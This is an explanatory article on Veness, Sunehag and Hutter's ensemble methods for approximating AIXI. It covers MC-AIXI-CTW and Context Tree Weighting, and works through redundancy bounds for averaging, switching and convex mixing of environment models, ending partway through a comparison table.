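# Veness, Sunehag and Hutter's ensemble methods for approximating AIXI

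## AIXI and its first working approximation, 2000 to 2011

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, published by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry this out, so using AIXI requires an approximation, and much of the work is predicting what the environment will do next. *On Ensemble Techniques for AIXI Approximation* (2012), which Joel Veness, Peter Sunehag and Hutter presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, adapts four methods of combining several predictors into a better one and gives bounds on prediction error. The paper is purely theoretical, with no agent or experiments. Its starting point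 was an agent that Veness, Hutter and three colleagues had already built.

### Actions, percepts and environment models

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. In each cycle $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $x_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. The agent bases each action only on the history, which is the list of all actions and percepts so far.

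An environment model is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken. Multiplying these probabilities cycle by cycle gives $\rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$, the probability of a whole sequence of percepts under a given sequence of actions. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, impose one requirement on such a rule, the chronological condition:

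$$\rho(x_{1:n-1} \mid a_{1:n-1}) = \sum_{x_n} \rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

The right-hand side adds up the probabilities of every possible last percept. This sum must not depend on the last action $a_n$, so an action can influence only the percepts that follow it. The model has no other restrictions, so its predictions may be random and may depend on the entire history.

The later theory uses code length, a measure from data compression, to compare models. A model's code length in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and lower is better. Redundancy is the code length of a combined model minus that of the best member of a comparison class. If the best model gave the percepts a probability of 1/8 and the combined model gave them 1/32, the code lengths are 3 and 5 bits and the redundancy is 2 bits.

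### AIXI's action rule

Hutter first wrote the agent's name with a Greek letter, as AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). In the notation of the 2010 paper, AIXI's action in cycle $t$ is

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \big(r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

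In the formula, $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum runs over all programs $q$ that output exactly the given percepts when they receive the given actions. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight. Programs whose output contradicts the history drop out of the sum, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. The term in brackets is the total reward up to $m$ steps ahead. The alternating maxima and sums, together called expectimax, do the planning. The formula takes the best action wherever the agent will have a choice and averages over the possible percepts wherever one will arrive.

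An equivalent form replaces the deterministic programs by environment models, which may involve chance. AIXI's predictor is then the universal mixture,

$$\xi_U(x_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\rho} 2^{-K(\rho)}\, \rho(x_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$$

where $K(\rho)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\rho$, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The sum covers every computable model, along with some that a program can only approach from below. If the true environment $\mu$ is computable, the expected squared errors of this predictor add up to at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$ over the agent's whole life, however long it lasts. Simple worlds are quick to learn.

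Neither prediction nor planning, the two halves of the rule, is feasible on a real computer. Prediction is uncomputable because the mixture has infinitely many terms, and no general method can identify all the programs that run forever without producing the next percept. A machine could approach the right value by running more programs for longer, but it could not determine how close it was. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI "limit-computable" and treats it as a formal definition more than an algorithm. Once the probabilities are known, planning takes a finite amount of computation, but the amount is impractical because the number of futures to examine grows exponentially with the horizon $m$. A small maze with 4 actions, 16 observations and 3 rewards allows 192 combinations per cycle, so looking eight cycles ahead gives about $2 \times 10^{18}$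 sequences.

In his 2000 paper, Hutter named uncomputability as AIXI's major drawback and proposed a bounded version. In every cycle, it runs all programs up to a chosen length for a chosen time and picks the output with the best provable value. The number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length, so this version, though computable, was useless in practice.

### Context Tree Weighting

Veness and his colleagues built an agent that keeps the structure of AIXI's action rule but replaces both of its parts. It predicts with Context Tree Weighting (CTW), a data compression algorithm that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method that was then successful in computer Go. The agent is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. An early version appeared in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010).

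CTW predicts one bit at a time, so the agent first encodes every action, observation and reward in a fixed number of bits. The basic predictor is a prediction suffix tree. It reads the history backwards from the latest bit, taking one branch for a 1 and the other for a 0, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit will be 1. For example, a tree might have three leaves, labelled "the last bit was 1", "the last bit was 0 and the one before it 1", and "the last two bits were 0". After the string 1110, this tree uses the second leaf. The tree's memory varies in length because it reads further back in some contexts than in others.

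The probability at each leaf comes from counting. If the bits that followed this context so far were $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator gives

$$\Pr(\text{next bit} = 1) = \frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

The Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator's probability that the next bit is a one starts at 1/2, rises to 0.875 after three ones and no zeros, and never reaches 0 or 1. The estimator is a Bayesian average over every possible bias of a coin, with starting weights that favour neither ones nor zeros. Its redundancy, the number of extra bits it needs to encode the data compared with the best fixed bias, is at most ½ log₂(n) + 1 after n bits, or about six bits after a thousand observations.

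This leaves the question of which tree to use. CTW uses all of them up to a maximum depth $D$. *Context Tree Switching* (2011), a later paper on the same family of algorithms, describes CTW as a "double mixture", because it averages over the shapes of the trees and over the probabilities at their leaves. The number of shapes explodes with depth: there are 5 at depth two, 677 at depth four and 458,330 at depth five. CTW avoids listing them by keeping a single full tree with a KT estimator at every node, and computing from the bottom up a weighted probability

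$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, P_{\mathrm{KT}}^{n} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P_w^{n0} \, P_w^{n1}$$

for each node $n$ with children $n0$ and $n1$. At the maximum depth, $P_w^n$ is just the KT probability. The left term covers the trees that stop at this node and treat all the bits seen in this context alike. The right term covers the trees that split the context by looking one bit further back. Each gets half the weight. Multiplying out the brackets from the root downwards shows that the value at the root equals the full sum over all trees, exactly and with no sampling error. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from root to leaf, so an update at depth five touches six nodes in place of 458,330 trees.

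The repeated halving also fixes the prior, the weight that each tree has before any data arrive. A tree $M$ gets weight $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$, where $\Gamma_D(M)$ is the number of its nodes minus the number of leaves at the maximum depth $D$. The three-leaf tree above has five nodes and, if $D$ is 3, a weight of 1/32. Larger trees start with less weight, and the average can fall behind any particular tree $M$ by at most $\Gamma_D(M)$ bits. The universal mixture also gives more weight to shorter descriptions, but it sums over every computable environment, while this average includes only trees of bounded depth.

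An agent chooses its own actions, so it does not need to predict them. Veness and colleagues therefore add the bits of each action to the context without updating the counts at the nodes. A single tree for all bits does not distinguish between bit positions, so a bit of the reward may share its statistics with a bit of the observation. The factored version, FAC-CTW, uses a separate tree for each bit of the percept. The tree for the $i$-th bit has depth $D + i - 1$, so its context covers the same stretch of past history as the other trees, plus the bits of the current percept that are already known. The overall prediction is the product of the trees' predictions. The computation per cycle depends on the depth and the percept size but does not grow with the history, which makes runs of millions of cycles feasible.

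The guarantee for FAC-CTW covers environments whose rules never change and in which the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles. In these environments, if the context trees are deep enough, the total expected squared error grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle goes to zero.

### Planning by sampled futures

The planner, ρUCT, replaces exhaustive look-ahead with a search tree grown from simulated futures. Each simulation starts from the current history and moves down the tree. On the agent's turns, it picks the action with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus for rarely tried actions. On the environment's turns, it samples a percept from the model. When it leaves the existing tree, it adds a node, takes random actions up to the horizon, and updates the averages along its path with the total reward. The predictor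 updates its counts during each simulation as if the events were real, then undoes the changes. As the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge to those of a full expectimax search under the same model. The agent can stop at any time and take the action that looks best so far.

### The experiments of 2011

The journal version, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), reports tests in nine domains, and the agent is not given the rules of any of them. All are small by the standards of robotics or video, but in most of them the agent can't observe everything. In a four-cell corridor and a 4×4 grid, every observation is the same, so the agent has to work out its position from its moves and rewards. In the Cheese Maze, different cells can look alike. In Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it (a penalty of 100) and one with gold (a reward of 10). It can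 also listen, at a penalty of 1, for a hint that is right 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent hears useful hints only while seated on a chair and must stand up before it can open a door. The other domains are TicTacToe against an opponent who moves at random, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, Kuhn Poker (a poker game with three cards) against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, and a version of Pacman with restricted sight.

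In each run's learning phase, the agent mixed its own choices with random ones. At various points the experimenters switched off the random choices and recorded the average reward over 5,000 cycles. This measures how useful the learned model is for choosing actions, but not the reward the agent gave up while learning. That loss was probably large in TicTacToe, because with the published settings the agent still made about three moves in five at random after 500,000 cycles.

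The team compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier agents that also learn from raw histories. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum described in 1996, grows a tree of situations and splits a branch when a statistical test finds a difference in future reward. Active-LZ, published in 2010 by Vivek Farias and colleagues, bases its predictions on the Lempel–Ziv compression method. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in every domain where they ran. The comparison covers eight domains, since Pacman was used to test only the new agent. TicTacToe was run only with U-Tree and MC-AIXI-CTW, because Active-LZ must list every possible percept in each cycle and there were too many. U-Tree had no public reference code, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own version and tuned it for each domain. It also became slow as it learned. The chosen settings allowed 50,000 cycles in two days, and some of its curves end early.

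The table shows how much experience and search MC-AIXI-CTW needed for near-optimal play on a workstation of the time. The last two columns compare the average reward per cycle under ρUCT and under a simpler planner, which tries each first action and then continues with random moves, without building a tree.

| Domain | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward, ρUCT | Reward, one-step rollouts |
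|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell corridor | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
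| Kuhn Poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Learning from scratch takes a lot of experience or computation even in tiny games. Kuhn Poker has only three cards and two actions, but near-optimal play took five million cycles, perhaps because the best possible strategy in the agent's seat earns only 1/18 of a chip per round, and the luck of the deal hides such a small edge. Tiger needed much less experience but over ten seconds of search for each move.

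Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. Success there takes several correct steps in order, and a planner that assumes random moves after the first step will seldom simulate the full sequence and reach the reward. This simpler planner scored −0.97, about what an agent would get by listening forever instead of opening a door. In most of the other domains it did as well as tree search, or nearly as well. Veness and colleagues attributed this to the modest tests they chose, in which an accurate model matters more than planning many steps ahead. If they are right, most of the agent's success came from CTW.

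Pacman was the hardest test. The maze measures 17 by 17 cells, the game has about $10^{60}$ underlying states, and the agent receives 16 bits of observation: the walls around it, any ghosts or food in a straight line of sight, a rough smell of food nearby, and whether a power pill is active. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the results show improvement but not how near the agent came to good play. The agent's reward rose both with more experience and with more search. Veness and colleagues observed that it had learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghost in view. The failure to chase ghosts is less serious than it sounds, since the paper's list of rewards contains no bonus for catching one. The erratic movement is stronger evidence of a limitation,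 since a cycle of Pacman takes up 26 bits of history and the trees had a depth of 96, so the predictor could look back fewer than four cycles.

Hutter called the agent the most powerful systematic approximation of AIXI so far, and thought it feasible for a variant to learn hundreds of other arcade games by trial and error. Researchers still use it for comparison, most recently in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026).

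### Limits and proposed extensions

The 2010 paper acknowledges that the agent does badly in any environment that a suffix tree of bounded depth cannot predict, and that it needs prohibitive amounts of experience when prediction requires a very large tree. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Exploration is another weakness. AIXI needs no special rule for exploration because its planning already includes the value of new information. MC-AIXI-CTW includes that value only if it pays off within the search horizon, which was between 2 and 12 cycles in these tests, so the agent also had to explore through random moves during the learning phase.

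One of the paper's two ideas for future work on the model class is to let a tree branch on the answers to any $D$ yes-or-no questions about the history, instead of on the last $D$ bits. A question could be whether Pacman has eaten a power pill in the last twenty moves, so the agent could use information from more than a few cycles back. CTW's recursion would still work and, apart from answering the questions, would take as little computation as before. However, someone must choose the questions, and poorly chosen ones would still leave out information the predictor needs.

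The other idea is to combine whole predictors. If $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are mixtures over two model classes, then

$$\xi(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \alpha\, \xi_1(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) + (1 - \alpha)\, \xi_2(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

is a mixture over both classes together, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It satisfies the chronological condition, so ρUCT can plan with it unchanged. An agent could in this way join CTW to a predictor built for images, or to several CTW predictors with different contexts. The formula is still Bayesian averaging, with $\alpha$ as a starting weight, and over time it comes to rely on whichever component has predicted the whole history better. It has no means of using one component in one phase of the agent's life and the other in the next, or of blending two components that are each right about different things.

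## The 2012 paper: averaging models and switching between them

*On Ensemble Techniques for AIXI Approximation* takes up the idea of combining whole predictors to build a strong environment model from the bottom up. A designer supplies several models, each suited to one kind of structure, and a general rule merges their predictions. Veness, Sunehag and Hutter took this approach from file compression, where it had already worked well. The methods were already known. They suggest that these methods could be used to combine several copies of FAC-CTW, each with a different notion of context.

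### Mixed predictors in file compression

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because an encoder needs less space to store a bit that the predictor gave a high probability. *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression* (Mahoney, 2005) describes PAQ, a family of free compression programs that combine many small predictors. PAQ6 has about forty. Some predict from the last few bytes, some from whole words, and others from neighbouring pixels or the leading digits of sound samples. After every bit, the program shifts weight towards the models that predicted it well.

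Mahoney compared programs on the Calgary corpus, a standard collection of test files totaling 3.14 million bytes. The everyday program gzip reduced it to 1,018,000 bytes. The best dictionary-free program of an older type, which relies on the longest matching context, reached 658,000, and PAQ6 reached 649,000. PAQAR, a variant with many more models, reached 604,000 but took an estimated 35 minutes, compared with two seconds for gzip.

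Mixing programs still rank near the top of Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks programs by how far they compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia. In the March 2026 update, a program based on a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, came first with 107 million bytes. The mixing program cmix followed with 108 million. A recent PAQ version was 11th with 125 million, and a plain CTW program was 96th with 212 million. The CTW program used less than 1% of cmix's memory, so mixing probably explains only part of the gap between them.

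An agent's history, unlike a compressor's data, includes actions, which the 2012 paper treats as side information for the models. Given any sequence of actions, an environment model is then an ordinary probability distribution over percepts, so the proofs from data compression carry over almost unchanged. The resulting bounds apply only to the history the agent produced, so an agent that never opens a door may predict all its percepts well and still know nothing about what is behind it. A short code length also does not guarantee a high reward.

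### Averaging

Averaging starts with a finite set $M$ of models and gives each model $\rho$ a positive weight $w_0^\rho$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The combined model is

$$\xi(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho \in M} w_0^\rho\, \rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

An agent needs predictions one percept at a time. If $h_n$ stands for everything the agent knows just before percept $x_n$, including its latest action, the same mixture takes the form

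$$\xi(x_n \mid h_n) = \sum_{\rho \in M} w_{n-1}^\rho\, \rho(x_n \mid h_n), \qquad w_n^\rho = w_{n-1}^\rho\, \frac{\rho(x_n \mid h_n)}{\xi(x_n \mid h_n)}$$

The right-hand equation is Bayes' rule. If a model assigned the latest percept twice the probability that the mixture did, the model's weight doubles.

The bound takes one line to prove. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any single term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives, for every model $\rho$ in the set,

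$$-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 w_0^\rho - \log_2 \rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

The redundancy against any member is therefore at most $-\log_2 w_0^\rho$ bits. With eight models of equal weight, this is 3 bits, however many percepts the agent has seen. The proof assumes nothing about the environment, so the bound holds for every sequence of percepts. Koolen and de Rooij (2013) point out in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* that the mixture also never predicts the whole sequence better than its best member does, because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

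Apart from running the models, the work per percept is proportional to the number of models, $|M|$. An agent that plans by simulation does much more of this work, because it also needs a prediction from every model for each simulated percept. MC-AIXI-CTW spent over ten seconds per move on Tiger with a single predictor, and ten predictors of that size would take roughly ten times as long. CTW also averages models, but it avoids this slowdown because its trees share their parts.

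### When the best model changes

Suppose model A always gives the next bit a probability of 0.9 of being 1, and model B a probability of 0.1. The data are 500 ones followed by 500 zeros. Encoding a bit takes 0.152 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 3.32 bits if the model gave it 0.1. Each model predicts one half of the data well and the other half badly, so each needs about 1,737 bits in total. Averaging the two with equal weights also takes about 1,737 bits, more than the 1,000 needed to store the data uncompressed. A predictor that used A for the first half and B for the second would need only 152 bits.

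Averaging adapts slowly because it weights each model by its performance on all the data so far. After 500 ones, A's weight is $9^{500}$ times B's. Each zero reduces this ratio by a factor of 9, so the two weights become equal again only at the end of the data. The bound still holds, because the mixture has done as well as the best single model, but that model is a poor standard here.

Switching raises the standard by averaging over sequences of models. A sequence $i_{1:n}$ names one model for each cycle, and the combined model is

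$$\tau(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{i_{1:n}} w(i_{1:n}) \prod_{k=1}^{n} \rho_{i_k}(x_k \mid h_k)$$

The weight $w(i_{1:n})$ is the probability that a simple random process produces the sequence. The process picks the first model uniformly. At each later cycle $t$, it keeps the current model with probability $1 - \alpha_t$ and otherwise switches to one of the other models, chosen uniformly. The switch rate $\alpha_t$ is $1/t$, so switches become less likely over time. Every model sees the full history, including the cycles where the sequence uses another model, so a model that learns can keep learning throughout.

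This sum has $|M|^n$ terms, or about $10^{301}$ for two models and a thousand cycles. The calculation is nevertheless cheap, because the next step of the random process depends only on the current model. All sequences that now end in model $j$ have the same possible continuations, so a single number $v_j$ can stand for all of them. It starts at $1/|M|$, and after each percept the algorithm sets

$$v_j \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_{t+1})\, v_j\, \rho_j(x_t \mid h_t) + \frac{\alpha_{t+1}}{|M| - 1} \sum_{k \neq j} v_k\, \rho_k(x_t \mid h_t)$$

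The left term covers the sequences that stay with model $j$, and the right term covers those that switch to it from another model. The algorithm computes the total over all models once and subtracts model $j$'s own part, so the work per percept is proportional to $|M|$, as with averaging. An earlier switching method, which Paul Volf and Frans Willems published in 1998, needed more work for each new symbol as the sequence grew longer.

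The update is a version of FixedShare, an algorithm that Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998. In every cycle, it moves a small share of each model's weight to the others, so no model's weight can shrink to almost nothing. In the example, B still has about 0.2% of the weight after 500 ones, and three zeros are enough to raise its share above half.

### The bound for switching

As with averaging, the whole sum is at least as large as any one term. The redundancy against a particular sequence of models is therefore at most $-\log_2 w(i_{1:n})$, and what remains is to bound this weight for a sequence with $m$ switches. The choice of the first model costs $\log_2 |M|$ bits. Each switch costs at most $\log_2 n$ bits for its timing and $\log_2(|M| - 1)$ for the choice of the new model. The cycles without a switch contribute factors of $(t-1)/t$. Most of these cancel when multiplied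 together, as in ½ × ⅔ × ¾ = ¼, and they cost at most $\log_2 n$ bits in total. Adding everything up and rounding slightly upwards gives

$$-\log_2 \tau(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) \le (m+1)\big(\log_2 |M| + \log_2 n\big) - \log_2 \rho_{i_{1:n}}(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

where the last term is the code length of the sequence of models. The bound holds for all sequences at once, and the algorithm does not need to know how many switches there will be.

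In the example, $m$ is 1, $|M|$ is 2 and $n$ is 1,000, so the overhead is at most 2 × (1 + 9.97), or about 22 bits. Switching therefore needs at most about 174 bits, compared with 1,737 for averaging. The overhead bound is fairly tight, because the right sequence has a prior weight of exactly one in a million, which corresponds to an overhead of about 20 bits.

The guarantee is useful only if switches are rare. If the best model changed every ten cycles, a thousand cycles would include 99 switches, and the guarantee would allow about 1,097 bits of overhead, which is more than the size of the uncompressed data.

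Switching also uses extra bits when no switch is needed. With $m = 0$, the bound is $\log_2 |M| + \log_2 n$, while for averaging with equal weights it is only $\log_2 |M|$. If all thousand bits in the example had been ones, averaging would need 153 bits and switching at most 163. The difference of $\log_2 n$ grows slowly but without limit, reaching 20 bits after a million cycles. Koolen and de Rooij trace this to the prior. The rates $1/t$ add up to infinity, so the prior gives no weight to the possibility that the switching ends for good.

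### Lowering the price of a switch

Herbster and Warmuth's original algorithm keeps the switch rate constant, which works well only if someone guesses a suitable rate in advance. By Koolen and de Rooij's bound for this algorithm, a constant rate of 1/1000 would cut the overhead in the example from 22 bits to about 13, but a rate of 1/10 would raise it to about 157. The rate $1/t$ requires no guess, but has moderately more overhead than a well-chosen constant rate.

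Koolen and de Rooij also analyse a rate that falls slightly faster than $1/t$, so that the rates add up to a finite number. If no switch is needed, the overhead compared with averaging is then at most 1.5 bits, however long the agent runs. Each switch can add slightly more overhead than before, by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of time. In the example, the limit on the total overhead falls from 22 bits to 18. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) had already proved a bound that depends on the time of the last switch instead of the total length of the data, so the growing overhead was avoidable when the 2012 paper appeared.

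Other work reduces the $\log_2 |M|$ bits needed to name the new model at each switch. With 500,000 models, this is 19 bits every time, even if the agent only moves back and forth between two familiar situations. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) gives a method with a smaller bound on the overhead when the best sequence keeps returning to a small set of earlier models, though the work per cycle is still proportional to the number of models. In *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026), a learned rule decides which models receive the redistributed weight. Switching to a model then adds less overhead if the rule gives it more weight, and more overhead if the rule gives it less. This result assumes bounded losses, so it does not transfer directly to code length, which is unbounded.

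All of these methods need a model in the set that suits the new phase. A single learning model could instead start afresh after each change, but nobody knows when the changes will come, and averaging over every way of cutting the data into segments takes time proportional to $n^2$. In *Partition Tree Weighting*, Veness, White and colleagues (2012) consider only the cuts that result from repeatedly halving the data. They average over these with CTW's recursion, which takes time proportional to $\log n$ per symbol. With only these cuts available, one true segment may have to be split into up to about $\log_2 n$ pieces.

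The saving can still be large. On the 500 ones and 500 zeros, a KT estimator, the bit-counting rule in CTW, needs about 1,005 bits. If it restarted at the right moment, it would need 11, and Partition Tree Weighting is guaranteed to need no more than about 48. That limit is much lower than the 174 bits for switching between A and B, because the estimator can learn that a run contains only ones, while A never gives a one a probability above 0.9.

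### Switching inside Context Tree Weighting

*Context Tree Switching*, a companion paper that Veness, Hutter and two colleagues presented at the Data Compression Conference in 2012, proves the switching bound. Its main subject is a new version of CTW, also called Context Tree Switching (CTS). At each node, CTW averages between stopping there and looking one bit further back, while CTS switches between the two. CTS therefore averages over sequences of trees, using the same order of time and memory as CTW.

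Switching between models can help even if the source of the data never changes. A small tree has few probabilities to learn and predicts well early on, while a large tree may be better once it has enough data. CTW compares them on all their predictions so far, so the large tree's poor early predictions count against it for a long time.

The team set the switch rate to one divided by the length of all the data so far. A natural alternative, one divided by the number of times the node had been in use, performed poorly, and the team could not prove a competitive bound for it. With the chosen rate, the bound on redundancy against a fixed tree of depth $d$ is $(d+1)\log_2 n$ bits higher than CTW's. For a tree of depth 48 and a million bits of data, the difference is about 122 bytes in a file of 125,000.

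The team tested both algorithms on 18 files from the Calgary corpus, including books, papers, program code and a picture. The basic versions give the cleanest comparison, because both used a depth of 48 bits and differed only in whether they averaged or switched at the nodes. CTS, the switching version, compressed 14 of the files to a smaller size than the averaging version did, one of them by 7%, and the other four to a larger size, by 1.5% at most.

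The team also compared an enhanced CTS with the best public version of CTW, written by CTW's inventors. CTS did up to 8% better and was worse on only one file, by less than 1%. With a depth of 160, it averaged 1.93 bits per byte over the corpus, compared with 1.99 for CTW and 1.89 for DEPLUMP, the best program in the comparison. The enhanced CTS also gradually discounted old counts and gave more initial weight to longer contexts, so these gains are not due to switching alone.

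## The 2012 paper: learning the mixing weights

Averaging is designed to predict as well as the best single model, and switching as well as the best sequence of models. The other two methods in *On ensemble techniques for AIXI approximation* are designed to match the best fixed convex combination of all the models' predictions, which is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. The paper calls this approach convex mixing.

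### Why a blend can beat every model

Models A and B always give a 1 the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. If ones and zeros alternate for 1,000 steps, each model again needs about 1,737 bits, and so does averaging. A fixed half-and-half blend gives every bit a probability of ½, so it needs only 1,000 bits. Unlike a context tree of depth one, the blend does not detect the alternation, but it avoids the many extra bits that confident mistakes require.

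Averaging also predicts with a weighted average at each step, but it does badly here because Bayes' rule changes the weights too fast. The weights start equal, so the first 1 takes one bit to encode. That 1 raises A's weight to 0.9, so the mixture gives the following 0 a probability of only 0.18, and encoding it takes 2.47 bits. The 0 makes the weights equal again, and the cycle repeats. Each pair of bits takes 3.47 bits to encode instead of 2.

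The switching bound is no better. It allows 1,748 bits with no switches and more than 11,000 bits with the 999 switches needed to always use the right model.

### The weight updates

If $\lambda_i^\rho$ is the weight of model $\rho$ in cycle $i$, the convex mixture is

$$\nu_\lambda(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{\rho \in M} \lambda_i^\rho\, \rho(x_i \mid h_i)$$

The algorithm fixes the weights of each cycle before the percept arrives, so the mixture satisfies the chronological condition and a planner such as ρUCT can use it like any other environment model. The loss in cycle $i$ is the code length of the latest percept, as a function of the weights:

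$$\ell_i(\lambda) = -\log_2 \sum_{\rho \in M} \lambda^\rho\, \rho(x_i \mid h_i), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \lambda^\rho} = \frac{-\rho(x_i \mid h_i)}{\ln 2\, \sum_{\rho' \in M} \lambda^{\rho'} \rho'(x_i \mid h_i)}$$

The right-hand formula is the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight. It is most negative for the models that gave the percept the highest probability. The loss is also convex, so it has no false minima in which a downhill search could get stuck. After each percept, the algorithm takes a small step against the gradient:

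$$\lambda_{i+1} = \Pi\big(\lambda_i - \eta_i \nabla \ell_i(\lambda_i)\big), \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon \ln 2}{\sqrt{i}}$$

The algorithm assumes that each model is $\varepsilon$-positive, meaning that it never gives any percept a probability below a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The steps shrink over time, and the algorithm does not require the agent's running time in advance.

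After a step, the weights usually add up to more than 1, so the projection $\Pi$ replaces them with the nearest valid weights. It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any that would become negative to zero, choosing the amount so that the result adds up to 1. This requires sorting the weights, so the work per percept is proportional to $|M| \log |M|$, not counting the work of running the models.

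Suppose the weights in the example are (0.5, 0.5) and the first bit is a 1. The blend gave it a probability of 0.5. The step adds 0.1 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.18 to A's weight and 0.1 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.02 to B's, giving (0.68, 0.52). These add up to 1.2, so the projection subtracts 0.1 from each and leaves (0.58, 0.42). Bayes' rule would have moved the weights to (0.9, 0.1). If the next bit is a 0, the weights move from (0.58, 0.42) to about (0.515, 0.485).

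### The redundancy bound

The guarantee comes from Martin Zinkevich's 2003 analysis of gradient descent. Let $\lambda_*$ be the best fixed weights in hindsight, and let $r_i$ be the extra loss in cycle $i$ from using $\lambda_i$ instead. Because the loss is convex, a step against the gradient tends to move the weights closer to $\lambda_*$ whenever $r_i$ is positive. If no gradient is longer than $G$, then

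$$\|\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_*\|^2 \le \|\lambda_i - \lambda_*\|^2 - 2\eta_i r_i + \eta_i^2 G^2$$

The projection cannot spoil this, since it never increases the distance to a valid set of weights. The distance can't fall below zero, so the extra losses cannot add up to very much. The version of the theorem that the paper uses limits their sum to $3GD\sqrt{n}$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two valid sets of weights. Veness, Sunehag and Hutter set $G$ to $\sqrt{|M|}/(\varepsilon \ln 2)$ and $D$ to $\sqrt{|M|}$. The redundancy against the best fixed blend is then at most

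$$\frac{3\,|M|\sqrt{n}}{\varepsilon \ln 2}$$

The square root grows more slowly than $n$, so the redundancy per percept goes to zero. But in the example, the bound allows 2,737 extra bits at $n$ = 1,000, for a total of 3,737, while averaging needs 1,737. The blend saves 0.737 bits per step, so the bound guarantees an advantage over averaging only after about 13,800 steps. At 1,000 steps it guarantees nothing, because even putting all the weight on the wrong model every time would take only 3,322 bits.

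This is a worst-case bound, so the actual total can be lower. Running the updates on the alternating sequence gives a total of about 1,006 bits, only six more than the best blend.

### Online Newton Step

The paper's fourth method replaces the gradient step with Online Newton Step, an algorithm that Elad Hazan and three colleagues published in 2006. The loss is exp-concave, which is a stronger property than convexity. A function $f$ is α-exp-concave if $e^{-\alpha f}$ is concave. Such a loss curves enough in the direction of its gradient for an algorithm to choose its steps more accurately. Online Newton Step adjusts each step using a matrix that accumulates past gradients, so that the weights move less in directions where the gradients have been large.

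Its redundancy is $O(\log n)$, meaning at most a constant times $\log n$. The matrix needs memory proportional to $|M|^2$. The projection is also harder, because the matrix now determines which valid weights are nearest, and finding them requires solving a quadratic optimisation problem after each percept. Veness, Sunehag and Hutter left an empirical comparison of the two mixing methods to future work.

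The table compares the four methods. The costs exclude running the models, and averaging starts with equal weights.

| Method | Comparison class | Redundancy in bits, at most | Time per percept | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Best single model | $\log_2 \lvert M\rvert$ | $\lvert M\rvert$ | $\lvert M\rvert$ |
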